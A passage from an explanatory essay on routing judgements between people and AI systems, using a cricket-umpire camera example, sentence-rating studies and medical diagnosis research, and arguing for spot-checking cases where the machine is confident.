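Routing gets about three quarters of the possible gain with 40% of the work. It works this well because, for a yes-or-no question, the best combined answer is the more confident partner's answer. Routing misses the rest of the gain because nobody knows how confident Jalal will be about a delivery until he has looked at it. If his confidence were known in advance, sending each delivery to the more confident partner would match the formula without combining any judgements.

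The third row of the table is probably the most useful in practice. If Jalal is judging a delivery anyway, adding the camera's score takes no extra effort. Jain and colleagues could have similarly used the AI's verdict to break ties between their human raters. Instead, they discarded it and recorded the tied sentences as inaccurate.

Routing works less well on real cases, because those that are hard for a machine are often hard for people too. At DeepMind, the human majority's accuracy fell from 80.6% on all the sentences to 71.3% on those where the AI had low confidence. Routing also leaves only one judge's confidence to rely on. An umpire who needs to be 95% sure before penalising a bowler may reach that level when two opinions agree, even if neither would be enough alone.

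The evidence from medicine is mixed. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which people and AI systems made more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined the two were more accurate than either alone, because people and AI systems made different errors. But Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should send most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

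These conclusions are compatible. The study of mixed groups pooled the diagnoses of people and machines, whereas the radiologists had to combine the judgements in their heads. Agarwal and colleagues recommend routing cases only as long as radiologists keep making the two errors described above. In Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar also argue for dividing the work, but Rajpurkar is one of Agarwal's co-authors, so this isn't independent evidence.

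Routing has another drawback, which grows over time. If Qodrat judges only the deliveries on which the camera is unsure, nobody finds out how often the camera is confidently wrong, or whether he would have caught those errors. Jain and colleagues could choose a good threshold because people had first rated all 1,918 sentences and the researchers had reliable answers to compare the ratings with. An organisation that routes its cases should keep sending people a small random sample of those on which the machine is confident, and check the results against the truth. Otherwise, it won't notice when the threshold has become wrong.
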